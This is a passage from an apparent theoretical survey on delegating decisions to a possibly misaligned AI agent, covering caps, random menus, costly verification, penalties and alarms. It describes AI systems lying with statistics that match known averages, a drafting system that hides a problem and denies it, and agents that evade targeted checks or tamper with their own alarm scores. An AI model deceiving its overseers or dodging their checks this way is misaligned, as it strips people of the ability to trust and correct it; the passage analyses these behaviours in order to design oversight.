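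A deliberately misleading agent can match the known averages exactly. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a decision maker who uses an AI system to decide which patients should receive a risky treatment. She gains 1 for each patient she treats correctly, loses 1 for each she treats unnecessarily, and gets 0 for each she doesn't treat. She knows that 40% of patients need the treatment. Suppose a trait divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and everyone in the smaller group needs the treatment while nobody in the larger group does. A misaligned system could report that two thirds of the larger group need it and that nobody in the smaller group does. This matches the 40% she knows, so she cannot detect the lie. She treats only the larger group and loses an average of 0.6 per patient across both groups, whereas an honest report would have gained her 0.4.

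The adjustment of 0.1 in the running example depends on squared loss. If the principal's loss were the plain distance from her ideal action, she would want exactly θ, her ideal in 95% of cases, and would have no reason to restrict the agent. If her loss were the fourth power of the distance, she would want about θ + 0.55. The more heavily her loss penalizes large errors, the further from θ she is willing to move the action in ordinary cases to reduce the error in rare ones.

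### Why refusing to delegate does not help

In the indistinguishable version, a principal who discovers that an agent would do something terrible in a rare situation is worse off if she takes the decision back, because she cannot see the rare event either. Her loss is 0.0747 higher when she decides alone than under the best menu, in every row of the last table. The irreducible loss is the same under every arrangement, so it gives her no reason to prefer one to another.

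Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, distinguish between trusting an AI system with every possible decision and trusting it with a particular kind of decision. For the first, they group together the states in which the system has the same beliefs and values. They prove that a principal should trust the system with every decision only if, whenever she prefers one action to another on average within a group, the system does too. The agent in the running example fails this test however rare the event is. If the agent notices the event, the principal wants an action 2 higher than the agent does in the rare group. If it does not notice, ordinary and rare cases fall into the same group, and on average she wants an action 0.1 higher than the agent does. She should still let the agent make this particular decision, because her alternatives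 are worse.

The calculation assumes that the event is equally likely whoever decides. Herrmann and colleagues point out that delegation can change which situations arise, because a capable AI system has options that the principal lacks. Suppose the probability of the event is 5% when the principal decides alone but higher when the agent decides. With B = 2, an increase to about 7% cancels everything the principal gains from the agent's knowledge of θ. Above that, she does better to take the fixed action of 0.6 herself.

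Refusing to delegate can also help if the principal has a safe default, an action with a small and certain loss in every state. Doing nothing is a safe default in Fudenberg and Liang's model because an untreated patient always counts as 0. The decision maker can also limit how many patients the AI system influences. If she knows that 25% of patients need the treatment and lets the system use only a trait that separates 1% of patients from the rest, a misaligned system can cause unnecessary treatment for at most 1%. This protection is weaker when about half the patients need treatment, because the system can then persuade her to treat either the 1% or the 99%.

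In the running example, a default with a loss below 0.1987 in every state would be better than the best menu. In the last row of the table, where the disagreement is 100 in one case in a thousand, a default with a loss of 9 would be worth taking every time. The size of the rare disagreement affects whether the principal should abandon the activity, but not how she should limit the agent.

The principal's own information also helps. If she could see whether the event had occurred, she could let the agent choose freely in ordinary cases and take the action 2.5 herself in rare ones, reducing her loss to 0.0042. But her information can make advice worse. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) reviews several papers in which the adviser's messages typically become vaguer as the principal's private information becomes more accurate. In one of them, by Ishida and Shimizu (2016), the adviser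 can no longer give useful advice once her information is accurate enough, even when the two parties want nearly the same thing.

### The assumption that the agent's ideal action rises with the state

Most standard theorems describe the state as a single number and assume the agent's ideal action strictly rises with it. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk assume that a higher state always makes higher actions more attractive to the agent. They later relax this so that a higher state only has to preserve any preference the agent already has for a higher action, but the state is still a single number. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) allows the bias to grow or shrink with the state, but also gives the agent one ideal action in each state.

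In the indistinguishable version, the state has two parts, θ and the event. We can reduce them to a single number, the principal's ideal action, which runs from 0 to 1 in ordinary cases and from 2 to 3 in rare ones. As this number increases, the agent's ideal action rises from 0 to 1, drops back to 0 and rises to 1 again. Crawford and Sobel's result that each message covers a single interval no longer holds. In the two-message equilibrium, the lower message covers the principal's ideal actions from 0 to 0.7 and from 2 to 2.7. A principal who receives it cannot tell which of the two ranges contains her ideal action.

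The other way is to use the agent's ideal action, m. This puts the agent's wishes in the right order, but the principal's ideal action is no longer a function of m, because it can be either m or m + 2 for the same m. The theorems then have to use the matched ideal, and a loss calculated from the matched ideal alone leaves out the 0.19.

In *Delegation and Discretion*, Armstrong (1995) assumes that the principal and the agent agree about which states call for higher actions, and he emphasizes the importance of this assumption. If the agent tended to choose lower actions exactly where the principal wanted higher ones, she should give it no discretion. The running example partly violates the assumption, because the agent follows the principal's wishes as θ changes but ignores the change that matters most.

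In Armstrong's model, the agent knows both the state and its own taste, and the principal cares only about the state. A judge who passes a harsh sentence, for example, may be dealing with a serious crime or may be a harsh judge. This mixes up states much as the rare event does, but the loss it can cause is limited. Suppose the event shifts the agent's ideal action by B and leaves the principal's unchanged. If B is small, an agent that wants 0.5 might be in either kind of state. If B is more than 1, the agent's rare choices lie outside its ordinary range, and a cap can rule them out. With an event probability of 5%, the irreducible loss is never more than about 0.007. When the principal's ideal action shifts and the agent's does not, a larger shift is no easier to detect, and the irreducible loss has no upper limit.

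The rare event may also be more likely at some values of θ than at others. If its probability is p(θ), the irreducible loss is B² times the average of p(1 − p). The following examples all have B = 2 and an overall probability of 5%.

| Where the event can occur | Its probability there | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Any θ | 5% | 0.19 |
| The top half | 10% | 0.18 |
| The top tenth | 50% | 0.10 |
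| The top twentieth | 100% | 0 |

In the underreaction version (last row), all of the loss that remains under the best menu occurs because the agent is unwilling to act on the rare states.

### An agent that should have stopped and asked

Suppose an AI system drafts contracts for a law firm. In one case in twenty, the file contains a reason to stop and ask a lawyer, such as an indication that the client has no authority to sign. The system detects this but drafts a normal-looking contract anyway, because its objective is to deliver a finished draft in every case.

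Drafting and stopping to ask are different kinds of action, so they have no meaningful average, and nothing corresponds to the floor at 0.2. The irreducible loss remains, because the argument for it requires only that the agent rank its options in the same order in both situations. If the system always prefers drafting to asking, giving it permission to ask changes nothing. Asking it whether anything is wrong does not help either, because it will say no if a yes would stop the draft.

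For each type of contract, the firm can therefore have a draft every time or a question every time. Suppose it loses 4 from a draft that should not exist and 1 from an unnecessary question. If 5% of contracts need a question, the firm loses 0.2 per contract on average by always drafting and 0.95 by always asking. Asking is better for a type of contract only if more than a fifth of those contracts need a question. Suppose one type makes up a tenth of the contracts, and 30% of that type need a question, compared with about 2% of the rest. The firm should then require a question for that type and a draft for the rest, which lowers its average loss to 0.15.

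This conclusion depends on the system ranking its options the same way in both situations. Suppose instead that it prefers not to ask, by 0.3 in ordinary cases and by 0.2 in problem cases. If the firm can make asking more attractive by 0.25, the system will ask in all the problem cases and no others, as it should. This small difference in preferences is enough to separate the cases because the system has only two options. Such a difference reveals much less when actions lie along a scale. If the agent in the running example wanted θ + 0.1 in the rare states, its choice would reveal the event only when θ + 0.1 exceeded 1, which is in a tenth of those states.

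The conclusion also depends on how much of the system's work the firm examines. Two drafts may have identical summaries but differ in a clause that the system would include only if it had seen the sign. A lawyer who read the full draft could then tell the two situations apart.

The model gives the same answer if the system failed to notice the problem, since it would produce the same draft. *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent* (Semenov, 2012) found that the best menu has a gap if the agent may be uninformed and has a small or medium bias. This does not carry over to an agent that knows θ and misses only the rare event, because that agent still prefers θ and the best menu still has only a floor. The practical remedy differs, however, because better information would help a system that would ask if it noticed the problem but would not change the behaviour of one that notices and drafts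 anyway.

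## When the principal does not know how often the rare states occur

The best menus in the last two sections depend on the principal knowing that the rare states make up 5% of cases, but she may not know how often they occur. *Delegation without Priors* gives the example of a firm entering a new market. Headquarters knows the local manager likes to build an empire, but it has too little experience of the market to judge how often large investments will be justified.

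Several papers from 2026 assume that the principal knows which states are possible and what both parties want in each, but not how likely each state is. She works out each menu's highest expected loss across all probability distributions over the states, and picks the menu for which it is lowest. Because a distribution can put all the probability on any one state, a menu's highest expected loss is its loss in the state where it does worst, or its worst loss for short.

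### Fixed menus with a constant bias

Suppose the state lies between 0 and 1 and the agent always wants an action b higher than the principal does. If the principal allows only one action, her best choice is 0.5, and her worst loss is 0.25, which occurs in states 0 and 1. If the menu lets the agent's choice vary at all, her worst loss is at least b². This is because either the menu contains an action between b and 1 + b, which is exactly what the agent wants in some state, or the agent sometimes takes an action above 1 + b, which is more than b too high in every state.

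The principal should therefore let the agent choose freely if b is at most 0.5 and fix the action at 0.5 if b is larger. The cap of 1 − b, which is best when the state is uniform, does not help her here because it does not bind in the lowest states, where she still loses b².

### Drawing the menu at random

The principal can lower her worst-case loss by drawing the menu at random and showing it to the agent before it chooses. *Delegation without Priors* gives an example with b = 0.5. With probability 1/3 the principal allows only the action 0.25, and with probability 2/3 she allows any action from 0.5 to 1. The worst-case average loss falls from 1/4 to 3/16, and it occurs in states 0, 0.5 and 1.

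| State | Loss if she allows only 0.25 | Loss if she allows 0.5 to 1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 0.5 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 9/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

The first menu does badly in high states and the second in low ones, so mixing them spreads the loss more evenly across states. A principal who knew the probabilities would gain nothing from mixing, because a mixture's expected loss is an average of the two menus' expected losses, and she could pick the better menu.

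The best lottery over menus brings the worst loss down to a₀², where

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1−1/b)).

Every menu in this lottery contains the default action a₀ and no action between a₀ and 2b − a₀. Some menus also permit an interval of actions above this gap, with a floor and a ceiling that vary from draw to draw.

| Bias b | Worst loss with the best fixed menu | Default a₀ | Upper end of the gap | Worst loss with the best random menu |
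|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.244 | 0.256 | 0.0594 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.408 | 0.592 | 0.1665 |
| 0.75 | 0.2500 | 0.481 | 1.019 | 0.2317 |

Randomizing helps most when b is near 0.5, where the two fixed options are equally poor. With a bias of 0.1 it changes almost nothing.

The formula comes from treating uncertainty about the action as a kind of price. With squared losses, both parties care only about the mean μ and the variance τ of the action that follows each state, and both dislike variance. If the mean rises with the state but stays below what the agent wants, the agent is tempted to act as if the state were higher. To remove the temptation, the variance has to rise as well, at the rate

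τ′(θ) = 2(θ + b − μ(θ))μ′(θ).

The principal's loss in state θ is (μ − θ)² + τ. Differentiating this and substituting for τ′ shows that her loss changes at the rate 2bμ′ − 2(μ − θ). If the loss fell below its maximum somewhere in the low states, she could let the mean rise faster there and start from a lower action in state 0, which would reduce the worst loss. The best rule therefore keeps the loss constant, which requires

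μ′(θ) = (μ(θ) − θ)/b.

This holds up to state 1 − b, where the agent wants the action 1, as the principal does in state 1. Any lottery that the agent prefers in state 1 − b is therefore one that the principal prefers in state 1, so the principal gains nothing by distinguishing among the states above 1 − b. Those states all get the same lottery, with a mean of 1 − b/2, halfway between 1 − b and 1. Solving the equation backwards from there gives μ(0) = a₀. The lottery in state 0 needs no variance, so the loss is a₀² there and in every state up to 1 − b.

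The default and the gap arise because state 0 has no variance. In that state the agent must take a₀ under every menu, although it wants the higher action b. It would instead choose any permitted action closer to b than a₀ is, so the principal has to forbid everything between a₀ and 2b − a₀. An interval cannot do this, because an interval that contains both a₀ and some high action also contains everything in between.

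To show that no rule can guarantee a loss below a₀², the paper constructs a distribution of states against which every rule loses at least that much. When b is 0.5, the distribution puts 18% of the probability on state 0, 30% on state 1 and the rest on states between 0 and 0.5, with the lower ones more likely. For any θ in that range, the average of all the states above θ is θ + 0.5. The agent wants this action in state θ, and the principal would also choose it if she knew only that the state was above θ. Alonso and Matouschek's forward bias is zero throughout the range, so a slightly tighter or looser limit makes no difference to the principal.

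The lottery can also be run as an application process. The principal announces the floor, and the agent either keeps the default or applies for more discretion. An application succeeds with a fixed probability, and a successful agent then chooses from the interval. Firms use a similar procedure for large projects, which must pass a review before the firm commits large sums.

### When the bias varies with the state

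If the bias is small in the low states and grows from there, the principal can let the agent choose freely in the low states. Suppose the agent wants 1.5θ + 0.1, so that the bias rises from 0.1 to 0.6. *Delegation without Priors* shows that the best rule then has no gap and allows every action from 0.1 up to a random cap. Applying the paper's formulas to this agent gives a cap of 0.6 with probability 1/3, a cap of 1 with probability 1/3, and otherwise a cap drawn uniformly between 0.6 and 1.

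The agent takes its own ideal action in every state up to 1/3, where the principal's loss is at most 0.267², or 0.071. Her loss is also 0.071 in the states from 1/3 to 0.6 and in state 1. The best fixed cap, 0.7, has a worst-case loss of 0.09.

When the bias rises linearly with the state, the best rule depends on the bias in state 0. A random cap is best below a threshold, and above it the best rule again has a default and a gap. The threshold is 0.4 when the bias rises by 0.5 over the range, as it does here. If the bias is constant or falls as the state rises, the best rule always has a default and a gap. For example, an agent that wants 0.75θ + 0.5 has a bias that falls from 0.5 in the lowest state to 0.25 in the highest. The default is 0.38, the gap runs up to 0.62, and the worst loss is 0.145. This is only slightly lower than the 0.167 for a constant bias of 0.5, because most of the loss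 comes from the low states.

### When the ideal actions cross

McGovern and colleagues also solve the problem for an agent that wants more than the principal in some states and less in others. They split the range of states at the one where the two agree and find the best rule for each side separately. Each side has up to three regions. The agent gets its ideal action where the disagreement is small enough. Further away, each state leads to its own lottery, and the states furthest from agreement may all share one lottery.

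Take the two mirror-image agents from the section on advice, which want 1.2θ − 0.1 and 0.8θ + 0.1.

| Arrangement | Worst loss, over-responsive agent (1.2θ − 0.1) | Worst loss, under-responsive agent (0.8θ + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses freely | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Best fixed menu | 0.0051 | 0.0100 |
| Best rule with lotteries | 0.0040 | 0.0069 |

The over-responsive agent gets its ideal action in all states between 0.18 and 0.82. Outside that range, the principal restrains it with lotteries, using one for all states below 0.08 and another for all states above 0.92. The best fixed menu permits actions from 0.07 to 0.93, the same limits as when she knows that the state is uniform. The limits are the same because, with a uniform state, her average ideal action over the states where a limit binds is the midpoint of her highest and lowest ideal actions there, and that midpoint also minimizes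 her worst loss.

The under-responsive agent wants to stay near the middle, and the principal wants it to move further out. If she offered the action 0.5 with certainty, agents in fairly extreme states would find it too attractive, so she makes the middle action risky. In state 0.5, where both parties want 0.5, the best rule gives a lottery with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.083. In state 1, it gives the action 0.917 with certainty. The principal loses 0.0069 in every state, including state 0.5.

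The side of the range with the larger worst loss determines what the principal can guarantee overall. Any rule that works for the whole range also works for each side alone, so it cannot beat the best rule for the worse side. The better side keeps its own smaller losses when the agent is over-responsive, but not when the agent is under-responsive. In one of the paper's examples, the agent's ideal action moves half as fast as the principal's, and the two are equal at 2/9. If the principal used the best rule for each side alone, the worst loss would be 0.005 below that point and 0.067 above it. But an agent just above the point could then act as if it were just below, and get nearly the same average action with much less risk. To prevent this, the principal has to add variance of 0.062 to every lottery below 2/9.

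### What happens to the running example

The published theorems assume that ideal actions change smoothly, but the running example is simple enough to solve directly for fixed menus. Under free choice, the worst loss is 4 in all three versions. The next table gives the menus that minimize the worst loss, and the expected loss from each if the rare states made up 5% of cases.

| Version | Menu with the smallest worst loss | Its worst loss | Its expected loss at 5% | Lowest expected loss at 5% with any menu |
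|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaction | every action up to 0.975 | 0.0006 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Underreaction | only −0.075 and 1.975 | 1.05 | 0.409 | 0.153 |
| Indistinguishable | only 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.083 | 0.199 |

With the overreacting agent, the principal loses nothing by not knowing the probability of the rare states, because the cap that is best when that probability is 5% also has the smallest worst-case loss.

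With the underreacting agent, the principal needs a much higher action in the rare states, and getting it raises her loss in the ordinary ones. The agent takes −0.075 in every ordinary state, so it does not use its knowledge of those states. If the rare states make up 5% of cases, she would do better to ignore the agent and always take 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.368.

In the indistinguishable version, the principal ignores the agent. At each θ she might want θ or θ + 2, and any menu that lets the agent respond to θ puts the action at least 2 below her ideal in some rare state. The single action 1.5 is never more than 1.5 from her ideal. If she knew that the rare states had probability 5%, she would let the agent choose almost freely.

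If the principal minimizes her worst loss, a disagreement that occurs once in a million cases affects the menu as much as one that occurs in half of them. Agreement still matters, because she lets the agent choose freely wherever this does not raise her worst loss. How much freedom she can give depends on the direction of the rare disagreement and on whether the agent's choices reveal it.

### When she does not know where the disagreement lies

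Suppose the principal no longer knows what the agent wants in each state, only that it wants between 0 and b more than she does. The bias can depend on the state in any way, so the agent may agree with her almost everywhere and want b more in a few states that she cannot identify. *Delegation without Priors* shows that she should use the same rule as if the bias were always b, and that her guarantee is the same.

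Under any menu, a smaller upward bias is never worse for the principal than a larger one. An agent with the smaller bias chooses an action x that is no higher than the action y it would choose with the larger bias. If y were closer than x to the principal's ideal, y would also be closer to the less biased agent's ideal, which lies above hers, and that agent would have chosen y. The largest bias is therefore always the worst case.

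In the overreaction version, the maximum bias is 2. A bias of 1 or more makes delegation useless in the worst case, so a principal who knows only this maximum should fix the action at 0.5, which limits her worst-case loss to 0.25. If she also knows that the agent overreacts only in states above 0.95, her worst-case loss is 0.0006. In this example, knowing where the agent overreacts helps her far more than knowing how often.

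Earlier work on uncertain bias assumed that the principal knows more of the probabilities. Tanner's method of sorting agents by the menu they choose assumes that the state is uniform, that the principal knows how likely each size of bias is, and that the bias is independent of the state. Caps alone cannot sort the agents, because the more biased ones would pick the highest cap. Adding a gap to the menu with the higher cap makes it less attractive to them, since they lose the intermediate actions and have little use for the low ones. A less biased agent minds the gap less because it also uses the low actions. This method does not work for an agent whose bias appears only in certain states, because such an agent has no fixed type to reveal by choosing a menu.

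*Aligned Delegation* (Frankel 2011, final version 2014) takes the worst case over the agent's preferences but assumes that the principal knows how the states are distributed. The agent makes many decisions, and the principal restricts them jointly. If she knows only that the agent prefers higher actions in higher states, the best rule is a ranking. For example, a school fixes the number of A's and B's, and the teacher decides who gets them. If the agent has an unknown constant bias, the best rule is a budget, such as a fixed class average. The teacher may want to give everyone higher grades, but once the average is fixed, the teacher and the school agree about how to distribute them. If the agent may also respond too strongly or too weakly to the state, the rule fixes both the average and the spread.

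In the underreaction version, a ranking would help a lot if the agent had many decisions to make at once. Suppose the agent ranks 100 cases by θ, and the principal assigns each position in the ranking her average ideal action for that position. The agent ranks honestly because, among a fixed set of actions, it wants the higher ones in the higher states. By a rough calculation, the principal's loss per decision falls from 0.153 under the best menu for a single decision to about 0.05, and to about 0.016 with a thousand cases. But the ranking works only because she knows that about five cases in a hundred are rare. In the indistinguishable version, a ranking would not help with the rare event, since the agent would ignore the event when ranking.

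McGovern and colleagues found that a principal who does not know how the states are distributed can do no better than to treat each decision separately, provided the two parties' ideal actions have the same form in every decision. Joint limits do not help her because, in the worst case, all the decisions share the same state, so the agent has nothing to rank.

Even a principal who knows the agent's ideal action in every state may not know how the agent ranks two other actions. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025) argue in *Robust Delegation* that this uncertainty explains why real menus are usually simple, because the agent has more room to exploit a sophisticated menu. They find that a menu without gaps is always best under this kind of uncertainty when the action is a single number.

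The best menu for the underreacting agent permits every action up to 0.547 and the single action 1.353, and it relies on the agent switching from 0.547 to 1.353 at exactly 0.95. If the agent minds overshooting two thirds more than undershooting, it never switches. It takes 0.547 in every rare state, and the principal loses 0.317, more than the 0.2 she would lose with no menu.

### Knowing the average

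The principal might know the average state, for instance from aggregate figures, but not the probability of each state. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) solves this case for a constant bias. The state is the agent's ideal action, which lies between 0 and 1, and the principal's ideal action is always lower by b. If the average state μ is greater than b, the best rule is a random cap and there is no gap.

Suppose b is 0.25 and μ is 0.5. The random cap is 0.75 half the time, 0.25 about 7% of the time, and in between otherwise. The principal's expected loss is then at most 0.0540 for any distribution with average μ. No fixed cap guarantees an expected loss below 0.0625, her loss with no cap. The random cap is never below μ − b, so the agent can always choose freely up to that point. If μ rises to 0.7, that point rises from 0.25 to 0.45, and the bound on the principal's expected loss falls to 0.0437.

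The default and the gap protected the principal in case the lowest states were very common. Once she knows the average, she can rule that out, and she can tolerate a loss of b² in low states. If the average is below b, she can no longer do so, and a random cap alone is not optimal. Jia also found that if the average can be anything, the worst average is a₀, which is less than b, and the guarantee is again a₀².

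Jia warns that the random cap relies on a constant bias. If the bias varies with the state, the same method may not produce a valid set of probabilities for the cap, and the principal may have to randomize over a floor as well.

### The case against planning for the worst

The most obvious objection to guarding against the worst case is the extra expected loss. In the indistinguishable version of the running example, a principal who does so accepts an expected loss of 1.083 when she could have had 0.199. If she has any reason to think the event is unlikely, that is a very large increase to accept for the protection.

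Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, raises a different objection, that the worst-case criterion often leaves too many rules tied. In the overreaction version, for example, the principal could permit every action up to 0.975 except those between 0.40 and 0.45. This gap makes some ordinary decisions worse and none better. But the agent is never more than 0.025 from the right action, so the worst loss is still 0.0006 and the worst-case criterion gives no reason to remove the gap.

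Kambhampati's remedy is to break ties with further beliefs. The principal starts with a belief concentrated on the worst states. If two rules do equally well under it, she compares them under a second belief, and so on until she has considered every state. This removes rules like the one with the pointless gap. A stricter version requires her to consider worse states first. When there are finitely many rules, this amounts to comparing their worst losses, then their second-worst losses, and so on. The stricter version selects efficient rules in models of selling and auctions, but in a model of a firm that provides a public good, it selects a rule that becomes severely inefficient as the number of people grows.

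A third objection is that a principal who faces several possible environments could design a richer rule that reveals which one she is in. Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, attribute this criticism to Tilman Börgers and reply that people could not be expected to play such an elaborate game as its designer intended. They defend worst-case design because it tends to produce simple rules that keep working when circumstances change. Their survey is mainly about auctions and similar problems, and this defence fits delegation less well. The guarantee carries over, since a rule does at least as well in every other state as in its worst one, but a lottery over floors and ceilings is hardly simpler than a cap. Jia points out that each draw from a random cap is still an ordinary cap, and concedes that lotteries over legal limits are uncommon in practice.

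*Delegation without Priors* also points out that the principal need not expect the worst state to occur, since she may want a rule that she can defend whatever happens. This is a good reason when the rule has to serve many divisions or many years, but a weaker one when she is making a single decision and has some evidence about the odds.

Other papers combine the two approaches. In *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) let the designer hold ordinary beliefs about some of what the agent knows and take the worst case over the rest. In one of their applications, the principal knows how the states are distributed but not how the agent trades off several decisions against each other. In *Robust Procurement* (2025), the buyer uses her own beliefs to choose among rules that pass a worst-case test. Under certain conditions, no other rule does at least as well as the one she chooses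 in every case and better in some, so Kambhampati's complaint does not apply. Herrmann and colleagues similarly judge a particular kind of decision by the agent's expected performance.

When disagreement is rare, the principal needs only a reliable upper limit on its probability. Suppose that in the indistinguishable version she knows that θ is uniform, that the rare event is independent of θ, and that its probability is at most 5%. Under the menu with a floor at 0.2, the agent's action is always closer to the principal's ideal when the event does not occur, so the worst case for her is a probability of 5%. That menu is the best one at 5%, so her guarantee is 0.199, the same as if she knew the probability was exactly 5%.

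## Checking the situation and making extreme choices costly

The agent chooses from a menu according to its own preferences, so a menu recovers little of the loss from underreaction, and almost none when the agent's choice cannot reveal the rare event. The principal may also be able to check the state at a cost, attach a cost to some actions, or keep the right to reject what the agent proposes. Economists have mostly studied these tools for an agent that always wants a higher action than the principal does. The calculations below are original unless a source is named, and they measure the cost of a check in the same units as the loss.

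### A limit with an escape clause

*Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) studies a principal who faces a better-informed agent biased toward higher actions. The principal can limit the agent's actions and pay to verify its information. If the cost of verification is low enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may take any action below the threshold without a check. If the threshold constrains it enough, the agent can ask for a check and receive the action that is right for the state. A law that caps a government's deficit has this form if the government may exceed the cap once an independent body confirms an emergency.

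The uniform benchmark with a constant bias b shows how such a rule works. Let c be the cost of a check. A state in which the agent takes its own ideal action costs the principal b², and a state that she checks costs her c. If c is above b², she should not check at all and should use the cap of 1 − b. If c is below b², the best rule of this form lets the agent take actions up to √c freely and grants a request only if the state turns out to be above 2√c. Her loss is then

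c − 4c^{3/2}/3,

which is what the best cap would give her if the bias were √c instead of b. With b = 0.1 and c = 0.0025, the threshold is 0.05 and her loss is 0.0023, compared with 0.0087 under the best cap. But she has to check 90% of cases, because an agent with a constant bias disagrees with her in all of them.

Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, in a working version, found that when checks cost more, the best rule may require them only for intermediate actions, leaving low and high actions unchecked. A high action can go unchecked if it is so high that only an agent in a high state would want it. The principal must be able to commit to checking inefficiently for this rule to work. If she cannot, the threshold with an escape clause is always best.

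### Who has to ask

In the overreaction version of the running example, a cap of 0.975 already reduces the loss to almost nothing, because the enormous action is never right. An escape clause becomes useful if that action is sometimes right. Suppose that one in five of the rare states is a real emergency, in which the principal also wants θ + 2. The agent wants θ + 2 in all the rare states, so the principal cannot tell from its choice which ones are real emergencies. The best cap is now 1.375, which is about 0.4 too high in the false emergencies and about 1.6 too low in the real ones, and the loss is 0.032.

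With an escape clause, the principal can return to the cap of 0.975 and offer to check any request for more. If the emergency is real, the agent gets θ + 2. If it is not, the agent gets 0.9, which is worse for it than the 0.975 it could have had without asking. Only agents with a real emergency ask, so the principal checks 1% of cases, and the clause is worth having as long as a check costs less than 3.2. If a refused request left the agent at the cap, agents in false emergencies would lose nothing by asking and might ask too. The principal could then be checking 5% of cases, and the clause would be worth having only if a check cost less than 0.64.

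The company that lets an AI system rent its servers could use such a clause. The system could exceed the cap whenever an engineer confirmed that the surge in visitors was real.

The same clause does not correct underreaction. In the rare states, the agent wants θ, which it can already get, and a successful request would give it θ + 2 instead. So it never makes a request, and the loss stays at 0.2.

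The principal could reverse the burden of proof by letting the agent take 2.975 without a check and requiring proof that the state is ordinary for anything else. The agent would ask for a check in every ordinary state. In the rare states it would take 2.975, provided that a refused request led to something even higher, such as 3. Her loss would be 0.95c, which is below the best menu's 0.153 if c, the cost of a check, is less than about 0.16. But she would be checking 95% of decisions to correct the other 5%. In the investor example, the client would make an enormous purchase unless the adviser proved that the market was ordinary.

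### Checks aimed at suspicious actions

An unrestricted agent that underreacts takes an action above 0.95 only in rare states. If the principal checks only those actions, however, the agent can avoid the checks with little loss. Suppose that she takes θ + 2 whenever she finds a rare state. In state 1, the agent loses 4 if she checks and overrules it, but only 0.05², or 0.0025, if it takes 0.95 to avoid the check. In the other rare states, it loses even less by doing so.

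The agent therefore evades even if checks are very unlikely. Any check rate above one in 1,600 makes every rare type prefer 0.95. The principal finds nothing, and her loss rises from 0.2 to 0.205 because the agent's action in the rare states is now a little lower.

Checking more actions makes the principal worse off. If she checks every action above 0.5, the agent takes 0.5 in the rare states, and her loss is 0.306 plus the cost of checking nearly half of all decisions, all of them ordinary. If she checks every action above 0, the agent in state 1 takes 0 and loses 1, which it still prefers to losing 4.

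When the agent overreacts, the principal wants it to avoid her checks. If she checks every action above 1 and overrules the unjustified ones, the agent in the rare states takes 1 to avoid the check. That action is at most 0.05 away from her ideal one.

### Checks at random

If the probability of a check does not depend on the agent's action, the agent has no reason to change its choice. It still chooses θ, and the principal corrects the action whenever a check reveals a rare state. Each check reduces the expected loss by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 in both the underreaction and the indistinguishable versions, so random checks are worthwhile if each costs less than 0.2.

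The saving is proportional to the number of checks, so the principal should check every decision if a check costs less than 0.2 and none if it costs more. If the alternative to checking is the best menu rather than free choice, the limit is 0.153 in the underreaction version and 0.199 in the indistinguishable one.

| Kind of check | Overreaction | Underreaction | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
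| The agent must ask for it | the agent asks, and the check shows whether the high action is right | the agent never asks | the agent never asks |
| Only suspicious actions | the agent takes a moderate action to avoid it, which suits the principal | the agent takes 0.95 to avoid it, and the loss rises to 0.205 | no action is suspicious |
| Random, whatever the choice | a cap does the same job for nothing | pays if a check costs less than 0.2 | pays if a check costs less than 0.2 |

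### Penalties and outside signals

So far, the worst that a check can do to the agent is correct its action. Now suppose that the principal can also impose a penalty P, in the units of the agent's own loss, if a check shows that the agent did not take her ideal action. She checks a share q of all decisions at random. In a rare state, an agent that takes θ expects to lose q(4 + P), because a check brings both the correction and the penalty. An agent that takes θ + 2 loses 4 for certain. It complies if

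q ≥ 4/(4 + P).

Once it complies, the principal's only loss is the cost of the checks, qc.

| Penalty P | Share of decisions she must check | Checks pay if each costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 36 | 10% | 2 |
| 396 | 1% | 20 |

Penalties also overcome the irreducible loss in the indistinguishable version. A penalty that depends on the event changes how the agent ranks its options in one situation but not the other, so the agent's action reveals which situation it is in.

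If the agent always complies, the checks never find a violation, and the principal is tempted to stop paying for them. But an agent that expects her to stop will no longer comply, so she has to commit to continuing the checks even when they look pointless, for instance by handing them to an auditor with a fixed quota.

The principal also needs something she can take away from the agent. In Ahmadzadeh (2026), *Trust with Evidence*, the agent must make an effort to learn which of two states holds, and it is biased toward one of the two available actions. The principal disciplines it over time through costly verification, by giving it less work, and by ending the relationship. Ahmadzadeh found that reducing the workload is always valuable, even when verification costs little. For an agent that values the work, losing future decisions serves as P.

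The principal can use a signal that the agent does not control to decide when to check. Suppose an alarm sounds in 80% of rare cases and 5% of ordinary ones, whatever the agent does. It then sounds in 8.75% of all cases, about 46% of which are rare. Checking after an alarm removes an expected loss of 1.83, about nine times as much as checking at random. The principal still loses 0.04 on average from rare cases in which the alarm does not sound.

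Combining the alarm with a penalty is even more effective. If the agent does not know whether the alarm has sounded, it expects a check in 80% of rare cases, and a penalty of 1 is enough to make it comply. The principal's loss falls to 0.0875c. With random checks at the same rate, the penalty would have to be about 42.

All of this works only if the agent cannot influence the alarm. If an AI system handles a security team's alerts, the team could base the alarm on a measure of data leaving the network, provided the system cannot alter that measure. An alarm based on the system's own severity scores would not work, because the system could lower them.

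### Wasteful costs attached to actions

A principal who cannot check the state can still make some actions unpleasant to choose. Economists call this money burning because it hurts the agent and benefits nobody. The leading example in Ambrus and Egorov (2017), *Delegation and nonmonetary incentives*, is bureaucracy, such as paperwork that an employee must complete before making certain decisions. In their model, the principal sets the amount of waste for each action the informed agent might choose. They showed that waste can be part of the best contract even if the principal can also pay the agent differently for different actions, as long as those payments have a lower limit, such as a minimum wage. Waste is more likely to be worthwhile when the principal cares more about the action than the agent does.

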